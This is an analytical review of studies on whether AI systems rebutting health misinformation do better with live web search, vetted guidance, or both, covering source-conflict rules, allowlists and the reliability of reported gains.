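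Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, built an early version of this loop. One model received a statement and could request up to ten searches. A second model, which never saw the statement, ran each query on the web and returned a summary. When a statement accused oil companies of price gouging based on prices in June 2008 and March 2022, the first model looked up the two months separately. But the models usually searched only once before answering, averaging between 1.1 and 1.7 searches per statement.

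The statements came from PolitiFact. Tian and colleagues sorted them into true and false, counting "half true" as true, and scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Model | No search | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.584 | 0.575 | −0.009 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.529 | 0.586 | +0.057 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.593 | 0.647 | +0.054 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 0.478 | 0.683 | +0.205 |
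| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.589 | 0.717 | +0.128 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.641 | 0.713 | +0.072 |

The gain of "as much as 20 percent" that Tian and colleagues report in their summary comes from the older GPT-4, which they tested on only 100 statements to save money. Only 11 of those statements were true, but they accounted for half the score because macro F1 weights the two labels equally. A program that labeled all 100 statements false would have scored 0.47, almost the same as GPT-4 without search. The other models were tested on 588 statements, so the January 2024 version's gain of 0.128 is more reliable.

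Nearly all of the improvement was on true statements. For the January 2024 GPT-4, F1 on false statements rose from 0.916 to 0.928, while F1 on true ones rose from 0.239 to 0.520. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku showed the same pattern. Without search, the models tended to call nearly everything false, which scores well on false statements when they make up 84% of the total. Search mainly reduced how often the models rejected true statements. That is useful for rebuttals, since a system that "corrects" accurate posts would soon lose people's trust, but it is not the same as catching more misinformation.

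PolitiFact was also the website the models used most, with nearly as many uses as the next nine sites combined. As in the tests of vetted collections, the models could often look up the correct answer, so Tian and colleagues blocked the site. GPT-3.5's score did not change, and the January 2024 GPT-4's fell from 0.703 to 0.669, still well above its 0.589 without search. (These runs used DuckDuckGo, a different search engine, so the starting scores differ slightly from the table.) Other fact-checks were still available, since Snopes and Check Your Fact were also among the ten most-used sites. With PolitiFact still blocked, returning fewer results per query lowered GPT-4's score further, to 0.647 with five results and 0.637 with two.

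The sources were fairly good overall, averaging between 0.76 and 0.80 for quality on a scale on which the *New York Times* scores 0.87. They leaned slightly left of centre. Tian and colleagues looked for a link between source quality and correct verdicts, with inconclusive results. The averages come from searches about political statements and may not carry over to health claims, which attract more people selling cures.

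One comparison bears on the argument about coverage. Tian and colleagues replaced the web with a copy of the English Wikipedia, a fixed but very broad collection, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.50, compared with 0.603 when it searched the web with PolitiFact blocked. With no evidence, it scored 0.593, so web search barely helped and Wikipedia did harm. Tian and colleagues conclude that the result confirms the value of the open web, but it is better evidence that a collection on the wrong subjects can distract a model.

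Search did not help with statements that were clear enough to judge without further context, or with FEVER-v2, a set of claims written from Wikipedia articles. On FEVER-v2, the January 2024 GPT-4 scored about 0.85 with or without search, while GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.759 to 0.710 with search. When a statement left out its location, search sharply lowered some models' scores. Tian and colleagues suspect that the models found information about the wrong place. Health rumours about "the hospital" or "the new rules" could cause the same problem.

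### Search engines, models and both on health questions

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025), in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, tested health claims directly, using 150 yes-or-no questions from a research competition on health misinformation. The 50 questions from 2020 were about COVID-19, and the 50 each from 2021 and 2022 covered general health, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. The organisers took the correct answers from medical consensus.

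Fernández-Pichel and colleagues sent each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and used GPT-3 to read each of the top 20 pages for its answer. Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the right answer. Most of the rest gave no clear answer, but 10% to 15% were wrong. Seven language models, answering from memory, were right about 80% of the time on average. Because the first figure is a share of pages and the second is a share of replies, the researchers also simulated people who skip pages with no answer, and the models still did better.

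Five models then received passages from Google's top results. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five did worse with a passage than without one. On the other two sets, passages generally helped, and they helped the weakest model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, the most. It went from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions when the prompt asked for expert medical advice. With only 50 questions in each set, few of the differences were large enough to rule out chance.

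When the researchers supplied three passages, the models hardly ever failed if all three gave the correct answer, but accuracy fell sharply if all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions.

Search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong. On the 2022 set, an average of 60% of the top ten results were correct, but only 4% were correct for those questions. This weakens the idea that search makes up for gaps in a model's knowledge. If much of the web is wrong about a subject, a model trained on web text will often have learned the same errors, and a search will return more of them.

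Both the models and the method are now old. The software sent the question to Google unchanged, and the model could not search again. Most of the questions also had settled answers, and search helps least with those.

### Newer comparisons with search on and off

The largest recent gains are on new claims. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) took claims about politics and finance from posts on X that had received a Community Note, a correction written and rated by volunteers. The test used 3,578 of the most recent claims, all from notes written in 2025. The scores are again macro F1.

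| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first, no search | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Every model scored best with web search. Comparing these scores with the direct-answer column overstates the effect of search, because GPT-5-nano and Grok 4.3 improved a great deal just from reasoning before they answered. Search added 0.11 to 0.21 over reasoning alone. Singh and colleagues found that the labels, which came from the notes, matched an independent fact-check for 90.3% of the claims they examined, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. A search could also find the same articles that the volunteers had cited.

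The closest health test shows no gain from search. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) collected real questions from the helpline of a US pancreatic cancer charity, and cancer doctors in specialist training wrote a marking scheme for each one. On 40 questions whose schemes asked for references, GPT-5 scored 73.8% without search and 72.8% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.8% without search and 63.9% with it. Chance could explain both differences, but the result is still poor for search, because the researchers had picked questions on which looking up a source should have earned marks.

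Zhao and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the models left out. When asked about clinical trials, one model explained the phases of a trial with search off but omitted them with search on. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text "crowds out" the model's existing knowledge. The models also often linked to general websites when the marking scheme required published research. GPT-5 supplied a suitable source for 83% of the criteria that required one, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 52.5%. The scores measure how complete an answer is, so a shorter, accurate answer could lose marks. Few of the questions resemble rumours, although one asks whether vegan food can stall cancer and another about high doses of vitamin C.

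*WildSEEK* (2026) reports that search did not meaningfully improve factual accuracy on general questions for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated figures from surveys, with 25 questions per survey. Search made the estimates worse overall, and on NHANES, a large US health survey, estimates made with search beat those made without it in only 25% of comparisons. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that test, seemed to benefit, and its gain could have been due to chance.

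None of these tests compared how a model handles new, false health claims with and without search. The results from politics and finance suggest that search would help with such claims, though it would probably do little for questions about established medicine, given the results on the cancer questions.

### Chatbots and recent propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US public broadcaster ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test used 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, so none was more than seven months old. The researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading question ("why did this happen?") about each narrative. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta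 AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a reply had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the counts for outright failures:

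- The chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 replies, or 7%.
- The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages, or 15%.
- The AI summaries that some search engines show above their links failed more often than the links did. There were 62 of them, and they still debunked a majority of the stories.

By these figures, nearly a fifth of the chatbots' replies neither debunked the false claim nor failed completely. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention that it couldn't find official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, by which point many readers would have stopped reading.

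The standard for search engines was lenient, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. On the other hand, the test included Russian propaganda, so counting Yandex, a Russian search engine, may have raised the number of failures. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links.

The test has two larger limits as evidence for choosing between vetted guidance and live search. It had no version with search switched off, so we can't tell what the chatbots found from what they had learned in training or could work out. It also concerned foreign propaganda, which journalists and specialist companies hunt for and debunk in print. They may never investigate a local rumour about a vaccine clinic, and health searches bring up more people with something to sell. NPR also found that state-aligned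 sources appeared more often in Claude's failed replies than in its successful ones. Still, the chatbots handled most of these stories within months of their appearance, when a vetted collection updated once a year would probably have contained nothing about them.

### Which claims need a search

There is good evidence that current models already know the settled facts of medicine, and a common objection to searching for those facts is that it wastes time and exposes the answer to bad pages. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven of the vaccine myths put to them at default settings. Medical experts found no substantial misinformation in the replies, whose main fault was that they were hard to read. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy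 across large language models*, asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT, the lowest, 86%. Chatbots may search the web by default, so the correct answers may not all have come from memory.

Simple arithmetic shows why search can help a lot in one test and do nothing in another. Let *m* be the share of claims that the model gets right from memory, *r* the share of its wrong answers that search puts right, and *s* the share of its right answers that search spoils. The change in accuracy is then:

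(1 − *m*) × *r* − *m* × *s*

Suppose that search corrects 60% of a model's wrong answers (an invented figure). If the model already gets 95% of claims right, search can add at most 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points, and spoiling just over 3% of the right answers would cancel that gain. If the model gets only half the claims right, search can add up to 30 points, and it would have to spoil 60% of the right answers to cancel that gain. The results fit this pattern fairly well. In Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' study, the models did well on COVID-19 from memory, and passages from Google mostly made them worse. In *CommunityFact*, the models had much more room to improve.

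Search should therefore add little for long-standing myths, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, or for basic facts about how an infection spreads. It may still help by giving readers a link to check, but it is unlikely to change the verdict.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checks published after the models' training had ended, and found that a model could often settle them with older facts. Many health rumours can be settled this way. If a post claims that a newly fashionable juice cures diabetes, for example, a model can identify the claim as doubtful from established facts about diabetes, even if the juice never appeared in its training data.

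Search should help most when the answer depends on something the model cannot have learned or is unlikely to remember, such as a batch that a regulator withdrew yesterday, a drug label that changed last month, a notice from a particular hospital, or a study that the post misquotes. It should also help with changes to official recommendations, which are much more common in some subjects than in others.

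A search can only find what somebody has published. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a test of four leading models on 63 fabrications from influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the rest. The researchers think the fact-checks worked mainly by entering the models' training data, but live search depends on them just as much. In the first hours of a rumour about a vaccine, the posts that spread it may be the only pages about it. A reply at that stage can explain what doctors already know about the vaccine and state that the rest is unconfirmed, which is about as much as a vetted collection could offer.

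## The case for combining guidance with live search

Anik and colleagues argue that guidance and live search can make up for each other's weaknesses. Guidance is reliable but slow to adapt, while web pages are more up to date but may lack nuance or rigorous checking. When the two are combined, the guidance can help filter out poor web pages. The researchers also expect the combination to earn more trust, because people tend to follow advice that rests on long-standing, peer-reviewed research and reflects current events.

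Guidance can help filter out a bad web page only if it covers the same subject. When a post claims that garlic cures COVID-19, official advice on treatment will contradict a page selling garlic capsules. But that kind of guidance can't be used to check search results about whether a local clinic stopped vaccinating on Monday. Filtering therefore works best for claims that a vetted collection could have handled alone. For the newest claims, the system has to judge web pages by other means, such as who published them.

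### How the system writes a rebuttal

Anik and colleagues built their system in 2025 around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It produces a reply in seven steps:

1. Software searches a collection of documents from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and WHO, both by meaning and by keyword.
2. Software also sends the whole post to the search engine DuckDuckGo and extracts key factual sentences from the pages it returns.
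3. A filter removes live results with low factual accuracy, so that the remaining ones have an average accuracy score above 0.65.
4. The system pools the two sets of evidence and keeps the ten passages that best match the post.
5. The model summarises these passages. Its prompt asks it to keep the key facts and remove anything redundant or speculative.
6. The model drafts a reply of under 120 words, which should open with empathy, refute the claim directly, give an example and cite two or three trusted sources.
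7. The model polishes the draft to make it clearer and more polite.

Several of these steps protect less than they seem to. Anik and colleagues do not explain how they scored the accuracy of web results in step 3, and results that average above 0.65 can still include a bad page. Step 4 ranks passages by relevance, so it does not favor a WHO page over a blog, and all ten passages could come from the web.

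The researchers describe the summary as the step that resolves conflicting information, but its prompt doesn't mention conflicts or specify which sources to trust. The drafting prompt then labels the whole summary "Verified Evidence", including anything that came from the web. In the polishing prompt, the researchers invite the model to add references from trusted sources but supply only the post and the draft, so any new reference would have to come from the model's memory.

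On a conference poster about the same system, Anik and colleagues leave for future work how the system should handle contradictory evidence and how it can decide which evidence to trust. The 2025 design therefore combines guidance and search results without an explicit rule for choosing between them.

### What the tests found

The researchers collected posts and comments from Reddit communities such as r/science and r/conspiracy. Human annotators labelled about 1,000 of them and found 330 that contained health misinformation. A classifier trained on these labels picked out 831 more, for a total of 1,161. When annotators checked 100 of the classifier's labels, they agreed with 88, so some of the 831 probably contained no misinformation.

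An LLM judge scored the factual accuracy of the replies out of 1. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets for the main test. The last column comes from a second dataset, MisinfoCorrect, which consists of false claims about COVID-19 vaccines on Twitter (now X).

| System | Reddit, main test | COVID-19 | HIV | Influenza | Vaccine posts on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
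| Guided prompt, no retrieval | 0.83 (0.20) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Guidance only | 0.81 (0.24) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Search only | 0.83 (0.19) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Full system | 0.86 (0.19) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The full system came first in the main test, but only 0.03 ahead of a well-prompted model that retrieved nothing. Scores varied from reply to reply, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Whether a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance depends on how many replies the judge scored, which the paper doesn't give for this test. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the judge scored replies to all 1,161 posts, but it could easily explain the gap if the judge scored replies to only 100.

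The results by disease are less consistent. The full system scored highest on HIV and influenza, but on COVID-19 it scored lower than guidance alone or search alone. Guidance alone did best on COVID-19 and worst on HIV, where it scored 0.11 less than the model with no retrieval. The choice of documents may explain this, because the sources Anik and colleagues list include an NIH site about COVID-19 and WHO's answers to common questions about it, but no site specifically about HIV.

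The main result also can't be an average of these columns. The guided prompt scored 0.83 in the main test, higher than its score for any of the three diseases, so the main test must have used different or additional posts.

On the vaccine posts from X, every system in the table scored at least 0.92, which left little room for improvement. The full system was 0.01 ahead of guidance alone. (The paper also has a row for a plain prompt with no guidance on style. All of its averages and standard deviations are identical for Reddit and X, which suggests a copying error.)

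People preferred the full system by a wider margin. Three annotators compared replies to 100 posts and chose the full system's reply as the most effective in 47% of cases, the guidance-only reply in 32% and the search-only reply in 21%. If each post counts once, the full system's lead over search alone is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over guidance alone could be. The annotators considered clarity, politeness and persuasiveness as well as accuracy.

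### Whether the combination explains the gain

The full system differs from the single-source versions in three ways. It has both kinds of evidence, it summarises that evidence, and it polishes the reply. To isolate the value of combining, the researchers would have had to remove one source and leave everything else in place, and they didn't run that test. They did remove the summary and the polish, with these results for accuracy:

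- Guidance only: 0.81
- Search only: 0.83
- Both sources, no summary or polish: 0.85
- Both sources with a summary: 0.87
- Full system: 0.86

The third figure comes closest to testing the effect of combining guidance with search. It is 0.02 above search alone, but some of that small gain could come from differences in the drafting prompts. The single-source prompt contains general advice on style, while the full system's prompt adds instructions to refute the claim confidently and give an example.

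Polishing lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.86 and informativeness from 0.82 to 0.78, but raised politeness from 0.79 to 0.88. In a separate comparison, people chose the polished reply over the unpolished one 72% of the time. The single-source systems had no polishing step, so polishing may explain much of the human preference for the full system.

The judge scored accuracy against the evidence the system had gathered, so a faithful summary of a bad web page could score well, and a true statement from the model's memory could be marked down. Anik and colleagues had people check 100 replies, and the agreement was substantial (a kappa of at least 0.69). But those people were also told to judge accuracy against the supplied evidence, so they could make the same mistakes as the judge.

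The researchers didn't measure recency, the main reason for adding search, or test whether the full system found news such as the bird flu vaccine announcement more often than guidance alone did. They used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare the wording of the two kinds of evidence. The average score was 0.0052 out of 1, which they take as a sign that the sources complement each other. But two passages about unrelated subjects would also score close to zero, as would two that contradict each other in different words.

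A better test would run the whole system three times: once with guidance, once with search and once with both. The summary and polish steps and the number of passages would stay the same. Half of the posts would be about something that had changed in the past month, and fact-checkers would work out the correct answers without seeing what the system had retrieved.

### Ranking by authority and date

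Systems from 2026 do more to assess which evidence is reliable. *PriHA* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a health assistant for Hong Kong that draws on a collection of official guidelines, community services and subsidy schemes. Each document is labelled with its source and the date it was last updated. A web search agent then looks for newer information, chooses pages from a list of approved sites and checks that the links work.

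A reasoning model receives both sets of evidence, along with rules for settling conflicts. Documents certified by the Hong Kong government rank above pages from other administrative sources, and outdated content ranks lower. In one example, someone asked whether Zhuhai People's Hospital accepts Hong Kong's health care vouchers for older people. The answer from the official collection was out of date because the government had since extended the scheme. Unrestricted web search returned loosely related pages. The combined system took the background from the collection and information about the extension from a recent authoritative source.

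Chan and colleagues compared four versions on 80 questions. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 5.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.24 |
| Web only | 2.54 | 2.23 | 3.88 |
| Official documents only | 3.50 | 3.35 | 4.34 |
| Both | 3.95 | 4.03 | 4.18 |

Adding web search to a collection of official documents raised accuracy by 0.45 points and completeness by 0.68. The accuracy scores are more meaningful than those of Anik and colleagues because the judge had reference answers from official publications. It is less clear that the gains came from newer information. A search of approved government sites could find the publications the questions were based on, so the search may only have filled gaps in the collection.

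The web-only version had no list of approved sites and didn't rerank results, so its poor scores don't show how well the combined system's search would have done alone. The paper is also inconsistent about completeness, since web search scores highest according to the text but lowest in the results table.

The voucher question was a fairly easy conflict to resolve because the newer source was also authoritative. The published rules don't specify what to do when an old government document conflicts with a new notice from a hospital, which is more recent but less authoritative.

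Always trusting the newest page can also fail because a new page can repeat an old figure. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a more careful instruction. The model must find the latest value that still holds on the date in question and ignore any value that a later, relevant document has superseded. This works for a clinic's opening hours or a dosage that an agency has revised.

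Choosing the newer of two conflicting sources does not work when one of them was never right. The classification prompt in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates conflicts due to outdated information from conflicts due to misinformation. When information is outdated, the date helps resolve the conflict because the older page was correct when it was written. When the conflict is due to misinformation, a system that went by date would choose a false page published this morning over a sound one from last year.

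### Different rules for different conflicts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, turn this distinction into a procedure. Their system compares five retrieved documents in pairs, which makes ten comparisons per question. A small classifier handles the clear cases and a language model handles the rest. The system then sorts each conflict into one of three types:

- For conflicts over time, it prefers the latest source and mentions that the answer has changed. One example is a query about vitamin D that brings up a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800.
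- For differences of opinion, it presents every view and names who holds it.
- For contradictions of fact, it scores each source and relies on the most credible.

The score for factual conflicts combines authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. A language model rates each source on these five criteria, and a formula then sets how much each criterion counts. If *p* is a source's share of the total rating on one criterion and *m* is the number of sources, the formula is:

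*E* = −(1 / ln *m*) × the sum of (*p* × ln *p*)

weight = (1 − *E*) / the sum of (1 − *E*) over all criteria

*E* is 1 when all the sources have the same rating on a criterion, and that criterion then gets no weight. The more the ratings differ, the more weight the criterion gets. In an invented example, an official page scores 0.9 for authority and 0.2 for recency, while a news article scores 0.4 and 0.9. If these are the only two criteria, authority gets a weight of 0.26 and recency gets 0.74, so the article wins easily. If the agency then updated its page and both sources scored 0.9 for recency, recency would get no weight and the official page would win on authority.

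Wang, Li and colleagues report weights of 0.312 for authority and 0.245 for recency, higher than for the other three criteria. The weights reflect how much the sources differ on each criterion, not how well it predicts the truth, so they don't show that authority deserves slightly more trust than recency in health.

The method still picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts that people had judged, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly and 71.2% when the five criteria had equal weight. Sorting the conflicts first also improved accuracy. On a set of questions into which GPT-4o had inserted contradictions, the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5% when the researchers treated every conflict as factual.

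On ConflictQA, another question set, ordinary retrieval answered 49.2% of questions correctly and the full method answered 68.9%. A single prompt that told the model to find, classify and resolve conflicts reached 63.1%. A developer could get most of the benefit from that prompt, which would be easy to add to the summary step in Anik and colleagues' system. However, the questions were general and the main model was GPT-4o mini, so the gain on current health rumours could be quite different.

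### Agreement between sources

Agreement among websites can be misleading because they copy from one another, and ten pages repeating a press release amount to one source. In ConflictRAG, removing consistency from the five criteria reduced the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1%. ConflictRAG also warns that the criterion can favour an incorrect majority.

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, tested how giving a model more kinds of evidence affects its judgment of claims. Their system searches Wikipedia, the medical research database PubMed and Google for both a claim and its opposite, so that it finds arguments on each side. Five models then judged each claim using evidence from one source or from all three merged. The datasets included PubHealth, a set of real health claims.

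| Model | Google only | All three merged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| Phi-4 | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.8% | 49.0% |

Merging the three sources helped Phi-4 and made little difference to the other models. On LIAR, a set of political claims, it lowered every model's accuracy by about nine to twelve percentage points, probably because PubMed and Wikipedia provided little useful information about politicians' statements. The three sources are not a vetted collection of public-health guidance, and the models date from 2024. Even so, the results suggest that adding more kinds of evidence will not necessarily improve a reply without some way of choosing among them.

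Biswas and Uzuner also measure the model's confidence in its verdict with each source and show these figures to users. Users can then see when the sources point to different conclusions, or when one supports the verdict only weakly.

### Keeping the answers separate

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a system that writes separate answers from the model's memory, a fixed collection and a live search, then compares them. This reveals disagreements that could be lost in a summary of pooled evidence. In a separate call, the model rates eight web documents as high, medium or low quality, based on authority, recency and type of content.

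The most difficult case is when memory and the collection agree but the web answer differs. The web may have found something new, or it may be wrong. CLEAR keeps the shared answer by default and has two procedures for reconsidering it:

- If the model that compares the answers favours the web, an "override guard" requires at least one high-quality web source. Without one, the system rejects the change. With one, it runs another search aimed at the disagreement and changes the answer only if the new evidence clearly supports the web's version.
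- If that model favours the existing answer, a "challenge audit" can reopen the case. It requires one high-quality source or two medium-quality ones, and the extra search must again clearly support the change.

The default relies on both the model's memory and the collection, but the two may not be independent. The collection includes PubMed, medical textbooks and Wikipedia, and the model has probably learned from much of the same material, so both could contain the same outdated recommendation. The challenge audit is meant for such cases, but it can only help if the search finds a good source.

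The gains depended heavily on the model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy across three sets of medical questions was:

- Memory only: 87.48%
- Collection only: 86.99%
- Web only: 83.20%
- Full system: 88.34%

The full system answered about 21 more of the 2,428 questions correctly than the model did from memory. The basic version of CLEAR raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-9B, a smaller model that knew less, from 72.2% to 80.0% on one set of licensing-exam questions.

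CLEAR had mixed results on open-ended health conversations. On 1,000 hard cases from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors, it lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242 but raised Qwen's from 0.318 to 0.344. Wang, Zhao and Chen suggest that the extra evidence interfered with answers that o3-mini already had right. Rebutting misinformation is more like these conversations than like an exam, so a system that adds sources to a strong model should be compared with a version without them.

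Larger studies of combined systems don't always isolate the effect of combining guidance with search. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes OrthoPilot, which gives doctors recommendations based on patient records, guidelines, research papers and live web search. In a randomised deployment with 8,240 hospital inpatients, OrthoPilot increased the number of cases per bed by 9.7%. The trial assessed the system as a whole, so it can't show how much combining guidance with search contributed.

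### Why one fixed preference fails

CLEAR starts from the existing answer, whereas ConflictRAG follows the documents when they contradict the model's memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticises both kinds of rule because they fix in advance which source to favour, whatever the question. One example is AdaCAD, which gives retrieved text more influence the more it changes the model's likely answer. On questions the model could answer correctly from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents supplied, compared with 20% for a model that simply read the same documents.

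A simple calculation shows why the subject matters. Suppose the guidance and a web page contradict each other and exactly one is right. Let *g* be the chance that guidance on this subject is right, and *w* the chance that the web page is, and assume that their errors are independent. The probability that the guidance is the correct one is:

*g* × (1 − *w*) / [*g* × (1 − *w*) + *w* × (1 − *g*)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that a web page is right 80% of the time. On a stable subject where guidance is right 95% of the time, there is an 83% chance that the guidance is correct when the two conflict. On a subject that changes every few weeks, guidance might be right only 60% of the time, and that chance falls to 27%. An agency that always preferred its own documents would therefore settle most conflicts correctly on the stable subject but get most of them wrong on the changing one.

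*g* and *w* are hard to estimate for a particular claim. An agency could set them roughly by subject, favouring guidance strongly for claims about how a virus spreads and less strongly for claims about vaccine supplies or clinic hours. None of the combined systems above tests such a scheme on health rumours.

### Showing the conflict or asking a person

A system can also report a conflict without settling it. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) does this for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), on which official guidelines contradict each other. It uses a vetted collection and no live search. Chen wrote a register of four known conflicts, including one over graded exercise therapy. When a question touches on one of these conflicts and the retrieved passages disagree, the prompt requires the model to give both positions and name who holds each.

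On questions about such conflicts, Grok-4.20 scored 87.6% from memory, 86.2% with ordinary retrieval and 92.5% with the full system. Chen designed both the register and the test, so some improvement was likely. A register also covers only conflicts that somebody has already noticed, so it would help with a long-running dispute between agencies but not with a disagreement that first appeared in this morning's search results.

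If official guidance rejects a miracle cure and a shop's website recommends it, a rebuttal that presents these as two views would make the false claim look respectable. ConflictRAG shows both sides only for differences of opinion, but its classifier was worst at identifying that type of conflict. A health system would need to show both sides only when the sources have some authority on the disputed question.

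The remaining option is to pass the case to a person. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose trusted sources occasionally disagree. Its designers leave open whether the system should prefer the local protocol or the most recent one, show both with their sources, or flag the conflict to the clinician. They argue that engineers need clinical partners to make such decisions.

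For an agency that publishes rebuttals, this would mean holding the draft until a staff member has reviewed the conflicting passages. The amount of work depends on what counts as a conflict. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other, and staff could hardly review more than half of all replies while a rumour spreads. With Qwen-3.5-9B, CLEAR ran only 123 follow-up searches on 2,428 exam questions, or about 5%, and changed the answer in 12 cases. If rumours produced a similar share, staff could review those cases and let the rules settle the rest, though social media posts are messier than exam questions and would probably need review more often.

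## Does limiting search to trusted sites solve the problem?

Many of the conflicts a combined system has to settle arise because the search brought in a page no health agency would have chosen. An allowlist, which names the only websites a live search may use, can keep such pages out. People choose the sites, and the search still picks up the newest pages on them. PriHA, the Hong Kong health assistant, searched the web this way.

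A list of trusted sites keeps other sites out only if software enforces it. A developer can instead put the list in the prompt and ask the model to prefer those sites, but this has much less effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt for Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 287 questions, once with the list in the prompt and once without it. Listed sites received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without it, so even with the list about four in five went to other sites. Unlisted sites aren't necessarily bad, but an agency that wants to exclude shops selling miracle cures can't rely on a prompt to do so.

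### Two neurology tests with the same 130 questions

The most direct evidence on enforced allowlists comes from University Hospital Düsseldorf. Neurologists there picked five points from each of 13 recent American Academy of Neurology (AAN) guidelines and wrote two questions per point, one asking for a fact and one describing a patient. Every system answered every question four times. Raters who didn't know which system had produced an answer marked it as correct, inaccurate or wrong. "Inaccurate" meant incomplete or slightly mistaken in a way that could mislead, and "wrong" included anything potentially dangerous.

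Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) ran the first test in late 2024, in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. Without search, seven models got between 25% and 60% of answers correct, and GPT-4o did best. GPT-4o reached 87% when it could search the 13 guidelines. A version of Llama 3.1 that could search the open web, sold by the AI search company Perplexity, reached 67%, but its lead over GPT-4o without search could be due to chance.

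The 20-point gap between the guidelines and the web is not a clean measure of either, because different models answered the questions and the document collection contained exactly the guidelines behind them. Search had one clear advantage, which was that it rarely invented references. GPT-4o invented at least one source in 42% of its answers from memory and 14% of its answers with the guidelines, while the Llama search system did so only once. The Llama system's mistakes depended heavily on what the search found. The researchers described retrieval systems merging contradictory guidelines and repeating an outdated dosage threshold from a retrieved snippet. They suggested limiting the search to authoritative sites such as the AAN's.

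A second study, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), tested limiting search to trusted sites in March 2025. Three Perplexity models answered the same questions twice, once with open search and once with Perplexity's own filter restricting search to aan.com and neurology.org, which hosts the AAN's journals.

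| Model | Correct, open search | Correct, two sites only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 8 points |

For comparison, the team also tested OpenEvidence, a search service for health professionals that indexes only biomedical literature. It got 82% right.

The gains are larger than chance would explain in all three models, and the developer only has to change a setting to get them. The allowlist does less to improve safety. It cut Sonar's share of wrong answers by a third, from about 12%. The two stronger models became more exact but hardly less likely to give a dangerously wrong answer, since nearly all of their improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct.

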